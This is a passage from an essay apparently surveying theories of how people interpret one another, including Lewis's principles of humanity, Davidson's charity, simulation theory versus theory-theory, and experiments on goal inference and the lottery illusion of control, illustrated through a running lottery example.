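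Dennett's remedy is to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as needed. Jago argues that nobody has explained how to do this. We might assume a lower general level of logical skill, or stop attributing the beliefs that take the most steps to reach. But a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can follow very long arguments about it and may miss much shorter ones in a neighbouring field, so no single level of skill or limit on steps describes her reasoning.

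An interpreter who uses herself as the model starts with human limits. She cannot see ten moves ahead either, so she does not need to revise her predictions downwards. This works only while her limits are close to the subject's. A grandmaster who asks what he would do in a beginner's position will predict moves that the beginner will never find, and he then has to revise downwards, which is the same problem Dennett has. Jago instead starts with a small set of beliefs and adds only what the subject could work out from them with the time and ability she has, so his solution does not rely on the interpreter resembling the subject.

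### Lewis and near-enough rationality

The philosopher David Lewis combined the two approaches. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) reconstructs his theory from articles and letters that span several decades. Lewis held that the concepts of belief and desire get their meaning from folk psychology, the shared and mostly unspoken understanding that guides how people deal with one another. Folk psychology presents people as acting fairly sensibly on what they believe and want, so whatever in us counts as beliefs and desires has to play roughly that role. Elliott calls this standard near-enough rationality, in contrast to ideal rationality. Someone who meets it is more rational than irrational overall but can still make mistakes. Lewis thought it would be absurd to conclude that only perfect reasoners have beliefs, and pointed out that ordinary people know we don't reason perfectly.

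The first part of Lewis's two-part theory consists of what he called principles of fit. In a simplified version, P gives the probability the subject assigns to each way the world might be, and U measures how much she would like it. P(·|e) gives her probabilities after she receives evidence e. P and U fit the subject if, whatever evidence she received, she would then do something whose expected value, calculated from U and P(·|e), is at least as high as that of any alternative.

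Fit excludes reading C, since a person who always picks the worst option is not maximising anything she wants. But it still allows many interpretations, because a difference in belief can make up for a difference in desire. On one interpretation, Ana cares only about money and, as in reading B, thinks her chance of the jackpot is ten times what it is. On another, she knows the real chance, but being a winner would mean ten times as much to her as the money. The ticket is worth the same to her in both cases, so she buys it. Teaching her the odds might help us tell these two interpretations apart, but Lewis argued that very different ones would still fit equally well even if we knew how she would respond to every possible course of evidence.

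The second part of the theory breaks such ties. Elliott calls its rules "principles of humanity", one of several names that Lewis used. They favour attitudes that we would consider "reasonable for one who has lived the life that she has lived". Elliott distinguishes three kinds of limit:

- Some basic desires make no sense to us, such as a craving for a saucer of mud that serves no further purpose.
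- Some hypotheses are too implausible for a person to take seriously before any evidence comes in.
- Some contents are too gerrymandered for anyone to believe or want. Nobody has a basic desire for a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

These are presumptions that an interpreter can give up for a particular person. Elliott compares them to the choice of a zero point and a unit for a temperature scale. Many numerical scales fit the order of things from cold to hot, and choosing a zero point and a unit selects one. The comparison is limited because Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures, while two interpretations of Ana can imply that she needs opposite kinds of help.

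Lewis's principles share a name with Grandy's but use a different test. Grandy's interpreter considers what she would believe and want in the subject's place, whereas Lewis's considers what is reasonable for someone with the subject's history. Lewis's interpreter can therefore find a monk's desire for silence reasonable even if she is sure she would never share it. This makes Lewis's test partly normative in Dennett's sense, but the standard of what is reasonable comes from folk psychology, and so from people like the interpreter. Elliott notes that Lewis left little more than a few sketches of these principles. They exclude the man who craves mud, but they do not help much with Ana, since the thrill of a draw and the hope of riches are both reasonable things to want.

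### Whether Davidson's charity escapes

Grandy published in the same year that Davidson was refining his own account of charity. In *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language*, Fitzgerald (2008) accepts Grandy's criticisms of Quine's principle, which was the one Grandy had in mind, but argues that they do not apply to Davidson's refined version.

Fitzgerald is right about the party. Davidson came to hold that an interpreter should use "everything we know or believe about the way evidence supports belief" to decide where to allow errors. He tolerated disagreement about theoretical or hidden matters more than disagreement about what anyone can see. Paul has misleading evidence about the man in front of him and no evidence about the man in the garden. An interpreter who follows Davidson will therefore conclude, as Grandy does, that Paul is wrong about the man in front of him.

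The case may not even refute Quine. Siantonas and Gibson both doubt that Quine wanted to maximise truth. Quine's rule protects what is obvious, and Paul's remark doesn't involve anything obvious. The case counts most directly against Wilson's rule of choosing whoever makes the most statements true, but Wilson would want more than one statement to judge by. If Paul adds that the man is standing by the window and wearing a green tie, three of his four descriptions fit the man in front of him and perhaps only two fit the man in the garden, so even counting truths gives the right answer.

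But Grandy's principle and Davidson's still differ over errors that no rule of evidence excuses. Suppose two people answer the hospital question wrongly. One says that the size of the hospital makes no difference, and the other says that the larger one will have more unusual days because 45 contains a 4. The first mistake is common but the second is baffling, so an interpreter who hears the second answer should check whether she has misheard. Both answers violate the rules about how evidence ought to support belief, so those rules do not explain why she should be so much readier to attribute the first mistake.

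Davidson did say that interpreters should allow for "the relative likelihood of various kinds of mistake". That likelihood depends partly on what people are like, not only on how they ought to reason. If Davidson meant to include facts about what people are like, his charity is close to humanity, and Gibson quotes Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig as observing that it is much closer than his critics supposed. If he meant to rely on norms alone, which is how Gibson mostly reads him, he cannot distinguish the two answers about the hospitals. Fitzgerald's defence therefore succeeds for reasonable errors like Paul's, but Grandy's principle still handles unreasonable ones better.

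### Similar, or merely explicable

If an interpreter may use facts about how people err, she could take them from psychology instead of using herself as a model. Toadvine's *Hermeneutics and the Principle of Explicability* summarises a view of this kind, which David Henderson developed in a 1993 book on the human sciences. Henderson argued against the view that interpreters must find people rational. No interpretation makes people fully rational, so none is adequate by that standard. Philosophers had responded by relaxing charity at later stages of interpretation or for certain kinds of error. Henderson thought these changes showed that interpretation was guided by a different principle. Under this principle, which he called the principle of explicability, an interpreter should attribute whatever our best account of human thought and society can explain.

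An interpreter who follows Henderson begins charitably, much as Quine's linguist does. This gives her a first approximation, which she needs before she can identify an apparent error precisely enough to investigate it. From then on, charity matters less and less, and she tries to explain what she finds. An irrational belief need not count against her translation if people are known to form such beliefs. Toadvine's example is a Baptist who agrees that the idea of an all-powerful God leads to a paradox but still believes in such a God. Surprising success also needs explaining. If someone with no training in statistics reasons flawlessly about samples, the interpreter should wonder whether she has understood him.

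Toadvine does not discuss Grandy, but Henderson's argument also counts against the principle of humanity. An interpreter's own mind is only one example, and it may not be typical. The statistician who cannot imagine getting the hospital question wrong can still learn from the experiments that most people do, and the grandmaster can look up how beginners play. Wherever careful studies exist, an interpreter will do better to rely on them than to ask what she would do, and she should trust the studies when the two disagree. Thagard and Nisbett's moderate charity rests on a similar idea, since it lets an interpreter call people irrational once she has an empirical account of what they are doing.

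A defender of the principle of humanity can reply that psychologists also need a principle of interpretation to start from. Gibson makes this point against the idea that Davidson could borrow an empirical theory of how beliefs and desires relate. To test such a theory, researchers must already have attributed many beliefs and desires to people. The psychologists who asked about the hospitals assumed that their subjects had understood the question much as they themselves would have. Henderson partly agrees. He holds that an interpretation and the psychology behind it are tested together, and that when they fail, either may be wrong. But he denies that the method simply confirms itself, because it keeps producing anomalies that nobody can yet explain.

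That is a good answer where anomalies can appear, as when researchers wrongly predict what people will say or do, but it is weaker for wants. The interpreter can draw on respectable psychology to explain Ana's purchases either as a mistake, because people overrate small chances, or as a pleasure, because people enjoy anticipation. Explicability therefore leaves her with the same two readings as humanity did. An experiment could measure how Ana judges odds and how excited she gets before a draw, but the interpreter would still have to decide whether Ana wants the excitement for its own sake or whether it is part of what leads her to waste her money.

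## Simulation: using one's own mind to model another

Grandy held that we predict other people by using ourselves as the model, but he did not explain how one mind can serve as a model of another. Later philosophers proposed a procedure they call simulation, in which the interpreter pretends to have the subject's beliefs and desires and sees what he himself would then decide. Quine had described something similar in 1960, in the same book where he took up Wilson's principle of charity. He wrote that to report what someone believes, we imagine ourselves in that person's state of mind and say what comes naturally to us in that state. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, dates the current discussion to 1986, when Robert Gordon published *Folk Psychology as Simulation* and Jane Heal published *Replication and Functionalism*. Goldman (1989), in *Interpretation psychologized*, defended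 a similar view and insisted that any account of interpretation must fit what interpreters actually do.

### Predicting what Ana will do

Suppose that the price of Ana's lottery ticket is about to rise from $2 to $5, and her neighbour Tom wants to know whether she will still buy one on Friday. On the usual account, which the encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* sets out, his task has roughly four steps:

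1. Tom works out what Ana believes and wants, and adopts those beliefs and desires in pretence. He might pretend to want money badly and to think that a ticket has a fair chance of winning.
2. He keeps his own attitudes out. Tom thinks that lotteries are a racket, and this opinion must not affect the result.
3. He lets his own decision-making work on the pretend beliefs and desires. Philosophers describe it as running "off-line", because it ends in a pretend decision and Tom does not walk to the shop.
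4. He notes what he has decided in pretence and attributes that decision to Ana.

If Tom finds himself keeping the $5, he predicts that Ana will stop buying.

Tom can go wrong at each step. At the first, he may be mistaken about what Ana believes or wants, or he may be right and still fail to produce the pretend state. Goldman later distinguished supposing that something is so, which is purely intellectual, from "enactive" imagining, in which a person tries to bring about in himself a state like the real one. Tom can easily suppose that he is short of money. It is harder for him, with a good salary, to feel the attraction that $100 million has for someone whose rent is due. The pretend state does not have to feel exactly like the real one, but it must be similar enough to lead to the same decisions.

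At the second step, Tom's own opinion of lotteries may influence the simulation. If so, he decides against the ticket at any price and concludes that Ana will too. Gordon called the extreme case "total projection", in which the interpreter makes no adjustment for differences between himself and the subject. The influence is hard to notice because Tom sees his view as a fact about lotteries rather than as one of his attitudes.

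The third step works only if Tom makes decisions in much the way Ana does. Suppose she knows the odds but gives small chances too much weight when she decides. If Tom shares this bias, he will predict her correctly without knowing that either of them has it. Otherwise, he can start from the right beliefs and desires and still make the wrong prediction. At the fourth step he may misread his own pretend state, for instance by taking a passing wish for a ticket as a decision to buy one. Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alan Leslie used people's wrong predictions to argue against simulation. In that argument, they reduced the possible failures to two, wrong inputs and a different decision-making system.

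### Explaining what she has done

To explain Ana's purchase, Tom has to infer the desire behind it, but his own decision-making runs from desires to actions, so he has to guess. He supposes that she had a certain desire, simulates the resulting decision as before, compares the result with what Ana did, and revises his guess if they differ. *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (Gordon, 2025) describes a process of this kind as "inverse planning", in which we reuse our own system for planning actions to form hypotheses about other people's goals.

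Tom has seen Ana buy a lottery ticket for $2. He first supposes that she wants money and knows the odds. When he imagines himself with that desire and belief, he keeps the $2, so the supposition fails. He then supposes that she wants money and greatly overestimates her chances, and this time he imagines buying the ticket. He would also have imagined buying it if he had supposed that she enjoys the draw. Both suppositions match what she did, so if he stops at the first match, his explanation will depend on which one occurred to him first. He will also miss any desire that never occurs to him.

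A mismatch does not show Tom whether to revise the desire, the belief, or his assumption that Ana decides as he does. Suppose again that Ana knows the odds but overweights them, and that Tom does not overweight them. As long as he pretends to want only money and to know the odds, he will keep the $2. If he never questions the assumption that she decides as he does, he will keep revising until he finds a desire that makes him buy, such as a liking for the draw, and he will mistake her bias for that desire.

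Armstrong and Mindermann's notation shows what Tom is assuming. He builds a planner for Ana out of her beliefs and his own way of deciding. If we call it p_T, he is looking for a reward function R that produces her observed policy π:

p_T(R) = π

Using his own planner lets Tom exclude reading C, on which Ana always picks what defeats her wants, and reading D, on which she wants nothing and buys by reflex, because he makes decisions in neither way. It does not exclude the degenerate form of reading A, on which she wants whatever she does, because anyone who wanted to miss her train and misspell her address would do those things. Tom can rule this out only because he cannot even pretend to want them. His planner thus breaks the symmetry between the readings, but he supplies it himself rather than finding it in Ana's behaviour.

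### The rival view, and the suspension bridge

Simulation has a rival called the theory-theory, which holds that we understand other people by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. This knowledge includes generalisations that link mental states to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. One might be that a thirsty person who thinks there is a drink in the fridge will go to the fridge. Few of us could write out such a theory, but its defenders say that we know it tacitly, as native speakers know the grammar of their language. If the theory-theory is right, Tom reasons about Ana from generalisations about people who want money and overrate their chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* explains that a simulator needs no such general information, because he goes through the other person's mental process himself.

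Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, compares the difference between theorizing about a mind and simulating it to the difference between two kinds of scientific model. An engineer can study a wing by writing equations or by testing a small wing in a wind tunnel. The equations describe an imaginary wing, whereas the small wing is a real object that behaves like the one she wants to understand. Someone who simulates another person uses his own mind as the small wing is used, as a real thing that behaves like the one he wants to understand.

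Goldman makes three objections to the theory-theory. Philosophers who try to state the laws of everyday psychology have produced feeble ones, which is odd if we use these laws all the time. It is also hard to see how a four-year-old could learn the laws, or even represent them. Davies replies that all three objections apply to grammar too. Linguists struggle to state its rules, people cannot report the rules they use, and small children still master them, but few people conclude that speakers have no tacit knowledge of grammar.

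A better argument comes from Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*. She allows that ordinary people know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but doubts that they have a theory from which they could derive what particular beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire. Suppose the lottery announces that unclaimed prizes will now go into the following week's jackpot. Whether Ana will buy more tickets depends on which of the thousands of things she knows seem relevant to her, and a theory would need principles for picking these out. Theorists of inference have found such principles very hard to state, and one version of this difficulty is called the frame problem. Tom does not need the principles, because he can think about the new rule himself and notice what seems relevant to him.

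Dennett objected that simulation cannot avoid theory. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on how much I know about the physics of bridges. If I pretend to be another person, my answer should likewise depend on how much I know about people.

Goldman replied that a simulation can rely on a process without relying on a theory of that process. According to Davies, he required the simulator to start in the same state as the subject and go through the same process, or in each case a relevantly similar one. A simulator who meets both conditions will end up in the same state as the subject even if he doesn't know how the process works. To find out where people stumble when they recite the alphabet backwards, Tom can recite it backwards himself. But a person who pretends to be a bridge has no cables or deck to sway in the wind, so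 he has to rely on what he knows about bridges.

This shows that simulation without theory is possible, at least where the two minds are alike. Where they differ, Dennett's comparison is apt. If Ana gambles compulsively and Tom has never had a compulsion, he has no similar process in his own mind to simulate hers with, and must rely on what he has heard about compulsive gamblers. Goldman accepts a mixture of simulation and theory. An interpreter might first simulate what he would do himself and then correct the answer using what he knows about how the subject differs from him. Godfrey-Smith suggests a different mixture, in which general knowledge supplies some parts of the picture and the interpreter's own reasoning shows how particular beliefs and desires would interact. Gordon wants to keep the role of theory as small as possible.

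### Whether a simulator has a theory after all

Heal defends simulation, but she thinks Goldman's description of it is open to a more serious version of Dennett's objection. She uses a definition of tacit knowledge that Davies developed. A person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its principles, a separate part of him does the corresponding work. When that part changes, all the conclusions that depend on the principle change together.

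Heal imagines that she could unhook her heart and use it for experiments. She learns that someone has climbed three flights of stairs, feeds her unhooked heart the matching inputs, and the answer "120 beats a minute" comes to mind. Her answers depend on the size of her heart, the strength of its muscle and its other features, just as they would depend on the principles of a theory of hearts. By Davies's definition, she tacitly knows such a theory. The theory would be unusually good, because it would automatically be true of any heart enough like hers and she could not forget part of it. The same reasoning applies to a mind that Tom runs off-line, so the difference between simulation and tacit theory seems to disappear.

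Davies hoped to preserve the difference between simulating and applying a theory by looking at what the simulator thinks about. When Tom pretends to share Ana's optimism, he imagines that the ticket might well win, not that he believes it might. Since his thoughts are all about tickets, the mechanism that leads from one to the next is not applying a theory about minds. Heal answers that Tom starts from the thought that Ana believes something and finishes with the thought that she will do something. Whatever happens in between, he gets from one claim about her mind to another, which is enough to satisfy the definition.

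Heal prefers to ask how our abilities depend on each other, and leaves open what goes on in the brain. According to the picture behind the theory-theory, knowing about lotteries is separate from knowing about people's thoughts about lotteries, just as knowing about babies is separate from knowing about bank rates. Heal disagrees. Someone who wonders what would happen if it rained uses the same understanding of rain as when it is raining, with some added sophistication, and has no second theory for possible rain. Likewise, to work out what Ana will conclude about a lottery, Tom has to think about the lottery. If thinking about thoughts is an extension of thinking about their objects, it cannot be a separate ability with its own theory. The article *Simulation Theory* reports that Heal later called this thinking alongside another person "co-cognition" and claimed that we can know without experiment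 that we do it.

Goldman is less troubled by the threat. In his 2006 book he argued that a process can be a genuine simulation even if some sort of theorising carries it out at a lower level. The label hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether Tom's readings are any good, because they depend on what Tom's own mind is like either way. How he could improve them matters more. He can add a fact about compulsive gamblers to an ordinary theory by reading a book, but that will not make him decide as a compulsive gambler does.

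### How much a simulator has to know about himself

Goldman and Gordon disagree about whether Tom has to look into his own mind. Michael, in *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, explains that Goldman needs introspection both for Tom to choose which states to pretend to be in and for him to recognise the state he ends up in, so that he can attribute it to Ana. Both steps require concepts such as belief and hope. A theory-theorist can say that we understand these concepts through the laws that connect them. Goldman rejects this appeal to laws, so he says that we know the states through introspection. He suggests that we tell them apart by features such as how certain we are, how pleasant the state is, and how the body feels. Hope is pleasant and uncertain, while despair is unpleasant and nearly certain.

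Gordon thinks Tom need not observe a state in himself and infer that Ana has one like it, because Tom can become Ana in imagination. Gordon began from the way we predict our own actions. If I imagine footsteps in the basement and ask what I shall do now, the answer comes to me as a decision would. To predict another person, I try to be her, as an actor becomes a character, rather than ask what I would do in her place. "I" then refers to her and "now" to the moment when she acts.

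Gordon borrows the philosopher Gareth Evans's routine for reporting beliefs. If someone asks whether you believe that Neptune has rings, you consider whether Neptune has rings rather than searching your mind for a belief. If you conclude that it does, you say that you believe it. Tom can do the same while he is being Ana. If he finds himself asserting that the ticket might well win, he attributes that belief to her.

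Michael points out that the routine works much less well for other attitudes. When Sammy says, "The Yankees will win," he may be hoping, despairing or merely predicting, and his response to an offer of champagne would depend on which. We cannot tell which it is by considering whether the Yankees will win. The article *Simulation Theory* adds that Tom does not actually become Ana, so he must recognise the state he has reached and attribute it to her. Otherwise, he has imagined being somebody else without forming any view about her.

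Michael proposes a compromise: we have the features Goldman describes, but we learn about them by expressing them. He cites experiments in which people chose between packs of cards and then bet on their choices. They chose better than chance although they thought they were guessing, and they did not bet more when they were right. In one version, they first rated each pack from −10 to +10 and said which they would choose if they could have only one. Their bets then matched their performance much more closely. Michael concludes that they became aware of their confidence through the ratings, without inspecting it directly. A defender of introspection could reply that the ratings prompted them to look inward. The experiments also concern people's own choices, so they support at most one part of an account of how people read others.

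This dispute bears on Gibson's point that an interpreter who follows the principle of humanity must already have interpreted herself. A simulator avoids most of this self-interpretation. Tom never has to describe how his beliefs and desires work together, because he simply uses them and looks only at the outcome. Goldman thinks Tom must still identify that outcome by introspection, while Gordon thinks he doesn't have to.

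### Goldman and the principle of humanity

Goldman considered three accounts of how ordinary people interpret each other: the principles of charity and rationality proposed by Davidson and Dennett, the theory-theory, and simulation. Jackman reports that Goldman rejected charity partly because we have no trouble attributing inconsistent beliefs to people. One of his examples is the paradox of the preface. An author believes every statement in her book, but also believes, as authors often admit in the preface, that the book must contain a mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true, but anyone who imagines having written a long book can see how she would come to hold them.

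Jackman also reports that Goldman equated his own view with Grandy's principle of humanity. Simulation is a way of following that principle, and it requires no premise about rationality. If Tom has never studied statistics, he can imagine hearing the question about the two hospitals, find that the size of the hospital seems irrelevant, and correctly attribute that answer to someone else without needing to know that it is wrong. An interpreter who presumes that people reason correctly would first have to work out the right answer, and would then attribute it to someone who had not given it.

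Simulation also makes the principle more definite, since on Goldman's account people must be alike in their mental processes. Tom can let Ana's beliefs and desires differ from his own by any amount, and he assumes only that the same steps lead from them to a decision. Total projection instead assumes that the attitudes are the same, which is why the interpreter picked the wrong man at the party.

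However, because Tom can attribute a wrong answer without knowing that it is wrong, he can simulate someone successfully and still not learn whether they have made a mistake. Suppose he and Ana both overweight small chances. He can pretend to want money, take in the true odds, and decide within the pretence to buy the ticket. He will conclude that she wants money and is choosing sensibly. He is right about what she wants, but he has no reason to explain to her why the ticket is a bad buy. To see that it is, he has to stop simulating and judge her reasoning, and his own, by some further standard.

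Grandy's principle and Goldman's account also have different purposes. Grandy tells an interpreter which translation to prefer, while Goldman describes how people arrive at their judgements. Goldman did not think that simulation could explain what it is to have a belief or a desire, because simulators so often get things wrong. A follower of Davidson can say that having a belief consists in its being part of the interpretation that makes the best sense of one's whole life. It is much less plausible that Ana wants a thrill whenever somebody simulating her ends up wanting one. Davies asks whether an idealised simulation, free of the usual errors, might explain what it is to have these states. He leaves this open, since a defender would also have to explain how real simulators fall short of the ideal. On Goldman's view, Tom's simulation is only evidence about what Ana wants.

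### Heal and the principle of charity

Heal's version is closer to charity. She holds that a thought explains what someone thinks or does next because of what it is about, and because it makes the next step rationally intelligible. When Tom reasons from Ana's beliefs to a conclusion, he draws it because it seems to him to follow, so he will tend to see her as reasonable by his own standards. This is weaker than presuming that she meets the best standards of reasoning, since Tom may make mistakes without noticing and attribute them to her as good reasoning. But he cannot attribute to her a step that seems to him to make no sense at all.

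It also means that Heal's argument covers less of the mind than Goldman's. If Ana tells herself that somebody has to win, Tom can follow the thought and feel its appeal. But suppose she buys three tickets because she has had three glasses of wine. The wine is not one of her reasons, and Tom will not discover its effect by thinking about lotteries. Goldman's account requires only that the same process take place in both of them, so Tom could drink the wine himself and see how many tickets he wants.

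Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, a reply to Heal, argue that "simulation" covers so many processes, including Heal's co-cognition, that it picks out "no natural or theoretically interesting category". They think it pointless to ask whether simulation or theory wins overall. Some of the processes clearly exist, including what they call actual-situation simulation, in which people observe their own response to the real situation without pretending anything. Whether people also predict each other by running pretend beliefs and desires off-line is much more controversial, and Tom would need this process for most of what he wants to know about Ana.

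### Whether charity and simulation compete

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Goldman's later book *Joint Ventures* presents simulation as a competitor to Dennett's intentional stance, on which we treat other people as fully rational. Jackman argues that charity in Wilson's original sense does not compete with either. Suppose a hiker meets a bear. By simulating him, we can tell that he will be frightened and want to get away, but not what the word "bear" means in his language. Wilson's principle is meant to help settle what the word means, and is irrelevant to whether he is frightened.

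Jackman also considers whether simulation might lead to charity. I cannot regard my own present beliefs as false, and when two of them conflict, I keep the one I hold more firmly. So if I simulate the hiker, I will treat the beliefs he holds most firmly as true. Jackman accepts that someone could argue this way, but notes that it would show only that we do interpret people charitably, not that we are right to.

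His reconciliation works for charity about meaning. It helps little with Ana, because nobody doubts what she means by "ticket", and the charity that matters in her case is the presumption that she is rational. That presumption can still be independent of simulation if rationality is a condition on having beliefs. How Tom arrives at a reading of Ana is a psychological question, while Davidson was asking what a reading must be like to credit her with beliefs at all. Even if Tom reached all his readings by simulation, it might still be true that none of them would credit her with beliefs unless it made her largely rational.

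Simulation and charity do conflict when Tom uses charity as a working rule for choosing between readings. If he simulates someone hearing the hospital question and reaching the common wrong answer, the strictest form of charity requires him to discard that result and look for another question the person might have been answering.

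## Experiments on how people read one another

Strict charity and simulation predict different behaviour only when people make mistakes, as many do with the question about the two hospitals. Experiments on sensible behaviour therefore cannot show which principle people follow, but they do show how much good sense people expect of others and how early in life they begin to expect it.

### Expecting efficient action

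In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues repeatedly showed twelve-month-old infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect, and these infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight to the large circle, even though the straight path was new to them. A comparison group that had first watched the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way showed no such preference. The infants who had seen the barrier in the way apparently expected the circle to take the shortest route available.

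This looks like a presumption of rationality in its simplest form, but its source is unclear. A one-year-old has been reaching for toys for months, mostly by the shortest route, and might be drawing on that experience rather than on a rule about how agents behave.

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum gave the same expectation a mathematical form in 2009. Adults in their experiments watched a figure move through a simple maze and judged which of several goals it was heading for. The researchers compared these judgements with a model that reasons backwards from actions to goals by Bayes's rule:

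P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely each goal is before the figure moves. P(actions | goal) comes from a model of planning in which the figure usually takes the steps that best serve its goal but sometimes makes a mistake. Suppose a woman at a crossroads is equally likely to want the café or the bank. She would turn left nine times in ten if she wanted the café, and three times in ten if she wanted the bank. Once she has turned left, the chance that she wants the café is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. In three experiments, people's judgements about the figure in the maze came close to the results of this kind of calculation.

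Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp (2017) studied preferences in a similar way. People saw what someone had chosen and what she had passed over, and judged how much she liked a particular item. They judged that she liked it more if she had given up several good things to get it, which is reasonable because someone who does that probably wants the item badly. A model in which the chooser usually picks her favourite option matched these judgements better than rules based on surface features of the choices.

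In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, both models assume a nearly rational planner and then infer the goal or the reward function. Ordinary observers seem to do much the same, at least when they watch a figure in a maze. But because hardly anyone gets lost in a simple maze, an observer who asked herself how she would walk to each goal would give the same answers as one who applied a theory of rational planning.

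Gordon points out that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum accepted this, allowing that people might be inverting either a theory of rational action or the process by which they plan their own actions. Gordon prefers the second account because the brain then doesn't have to store a theory of something it can already do. He also cites evidence that watching another person move interferes with one's own movements, especially when the other person is reaching for a visible goal, which suggests that acting and watching draw on some of the same resources. This is good evidence about reaching and walking, but most of what an interpreter wants to know about a person like Ana concerns beliefs and desires that no movement shows.

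### Starting from one's own view

Nicholas Epley and colleagues (2004) argued that people take their own view of a situation as a first guess about someone else's, then adjust it until the answer seems plausible. In their experiments, people's estimates of what others would perceive stayed close to their own perceptions. People took longer to say that someone else would see things differently than to say that he would see them the same way. Their estimates were closer to their own views when they had to hurry, and further from them when they were paid for accuracy. If people worked out the other person's view from scratch, they would have no reason to err towards their own when short of time.

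Shinsuke Suzuki and colleagues (2012) looked for the same starting point in the brain. They scanned people who were learning by trial and error which of two options paid off more often, and who also had to predict another person's choices in a similar task. Such learning depends on prediction errors, the gaps between what someone expected and what happened. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracked the gap between expected and actual reward both when people chose for themselves and when they followed the other person's results, as if the observer had been the one choosing. But this did not fully explain how people learned to predict the other person. Other parts of the prefrontal cortex tracked the gap between the choice the observer had predicted and the one the other person made. Observers therefore seem to have used their own way of valuing things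 and corrected it by watching what the other person did.

The rewards in that task were visible. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, describes a case where the explanation for an action is hidden. A man stops at the gym on his way to work on a Monday morning, finds it closed, and remembers that it is a national holiday. To understand why he went, an observer has to know that he had forgotten the holiday. She can't see him forget, and he felt nothing while forgetting, so even reproducing all his feelings would not give her the explanation. She could pretend not to know about the holiday, but she would first have to guess that he did not know.

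Even so, Saxe agrees with Gordon about where people begin. In a message he quotes, she writes that most everyday explanations of action refer to facts rather than beliefs. We say that a woman stepped aside because there was a puddle, and that she believed there was one mainly when we suspect there wasn't. Interpreters start by assuming that everyone acts in the world as they themselves see it, and mention beliefs when that assumption fails.

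Someone who predicts others by using a theory of minds might also need to start from their own beliefs. Stich and Nichols imagine that Nichols has to predict whom Stich would expect to become president if Bill Clinton died in office. Nichols cannot work this out from a theory of inference unless he also knows whether Stich believes that Al Gore is the vice-president, which they have never discussed. The obvious solution is for Nichols to assume that Stich shares his beliefs. Stich and Nichols say they know of hardly any other serious proposal for how such a theory could work. A tendency to start from one's own beliefs is therefore evidence of projection, but not evidence that people run their own reasoning on those beliefs.

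### The argument from error

The most direct test of simulation uses mistakes that surprise people. Stich and Nichols reason that if I predict your decision by imagining myself in your situation and deciding what to do, whatever influences your decision will also influence my pretend one, even if I don't know about that influence. If I rely on a theory of psychology instead, my prediction will be wrong when the theory leaves out an influence. So researchers should find an influence that few people know about, show observers everything relevant, and see whether they predict its effect.

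In *Second Thoughts on Simulation* (1995), Stich and Nichols treated theory and off-line simulation as the only plausible accounts of how people predict behaviour, and as mutually exclusive. If that is right, failed predictions are evidence both against simulation and for theory.

Their best-known test concerned lottery tickets. Ellen Langer had reported in 1975 that people who chose their own ticket asked for a higher price to sell it back than people who were given one. Stich, Nichols and their collaborators repeated the experiment (*Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, 1996). They then showed observers a videotape of a person going through it, either choosing his ticket or being handed one by the experimenter. Nichols, Stich and Leslie explain in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995) that the tape included the distribution of the tickets, some grammar questions to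 fill the time, and the request for a selling price. Observers used the same answer sheet as the person on the tape to predict his grammar answers and his price. The lottery participants had shown Langer's effect, but observers who saw the choice version did not predict higher prices than those who saw the other.

Anton Kühberger and colleagues then ran four experiments under the same conditions and never found the difference in prices that the observers had supposedly missed. They concluded that the effect depends on some unknown combination of factors, which makes it a poor test of simulation.

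Nichols and colleagues replied that other researchers had found that choice makes people feel more in control of chance. In one study, people could win an attractive or an unattractive prize, depending on which of two marbles was drawn from a can. Those who drew the marble themselves, without looking, felt more able to influence its colour than those for whom the experimenter drew it. Nichols and colleagues also suggested that Kühberger's participants, who were presumably Austrian, might differ from Americans. But they mainly argued that it didn't matter whether the effect was easy to produce. It had appeared in their own experiment, and whatever caused it was on the tape, so observers who were simulating should have predicted it.

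That argument assumes that something caused the difference. If it arose by chance, because the people who chose their tickets happened to be people who would ask for more anyway, then nothing on the tape would have revealed it, and an observer who failed to predict it would not have been mistaken about anyone's mind.

A much larger investigation has since made the effect look doubtful. For *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants, and they say they initially expected a robust effect. In one experiment, 794 people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the winning number was among them. On a scale from 1 to 9, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on average and the others at 5.45. In another experiment, 399 people could bet any part of 50 cents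 on a number, and both groups bet an average of 21 cents.

In the few cases where choosers seemed more confident, Klusowski and colleagues attributed this to what people already believed. Suppose some people think the middle of three tickets is luckier, whatever the experimenter says. If they can choose, they take it and feel confident, but if they are given a ticket at random, most of them get a different one. Choosers will then be more confident on average, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs.

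Klusowski and colleagues measured how likely people felt they were to win and how much they bet, not the price at which they would sell, so Langer's participants may still have asked more for tickets they had chosen. They might have had a favourite, since the tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, or they might have dreaded selling a ticket and then seeing it win. But if choosing does not make people feel luckier, Stich and Nichols's observers may have understood the ticket holders' beliefs quite well. Stich and Nichols had also cited a supposedly unpredictable tendency to prefer the rightmost of several identical products. In later experiments, the preference appeared only when the products were arranged in a particular way, and people who could properly imagine the situation predicted it.

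### Owners and buyers

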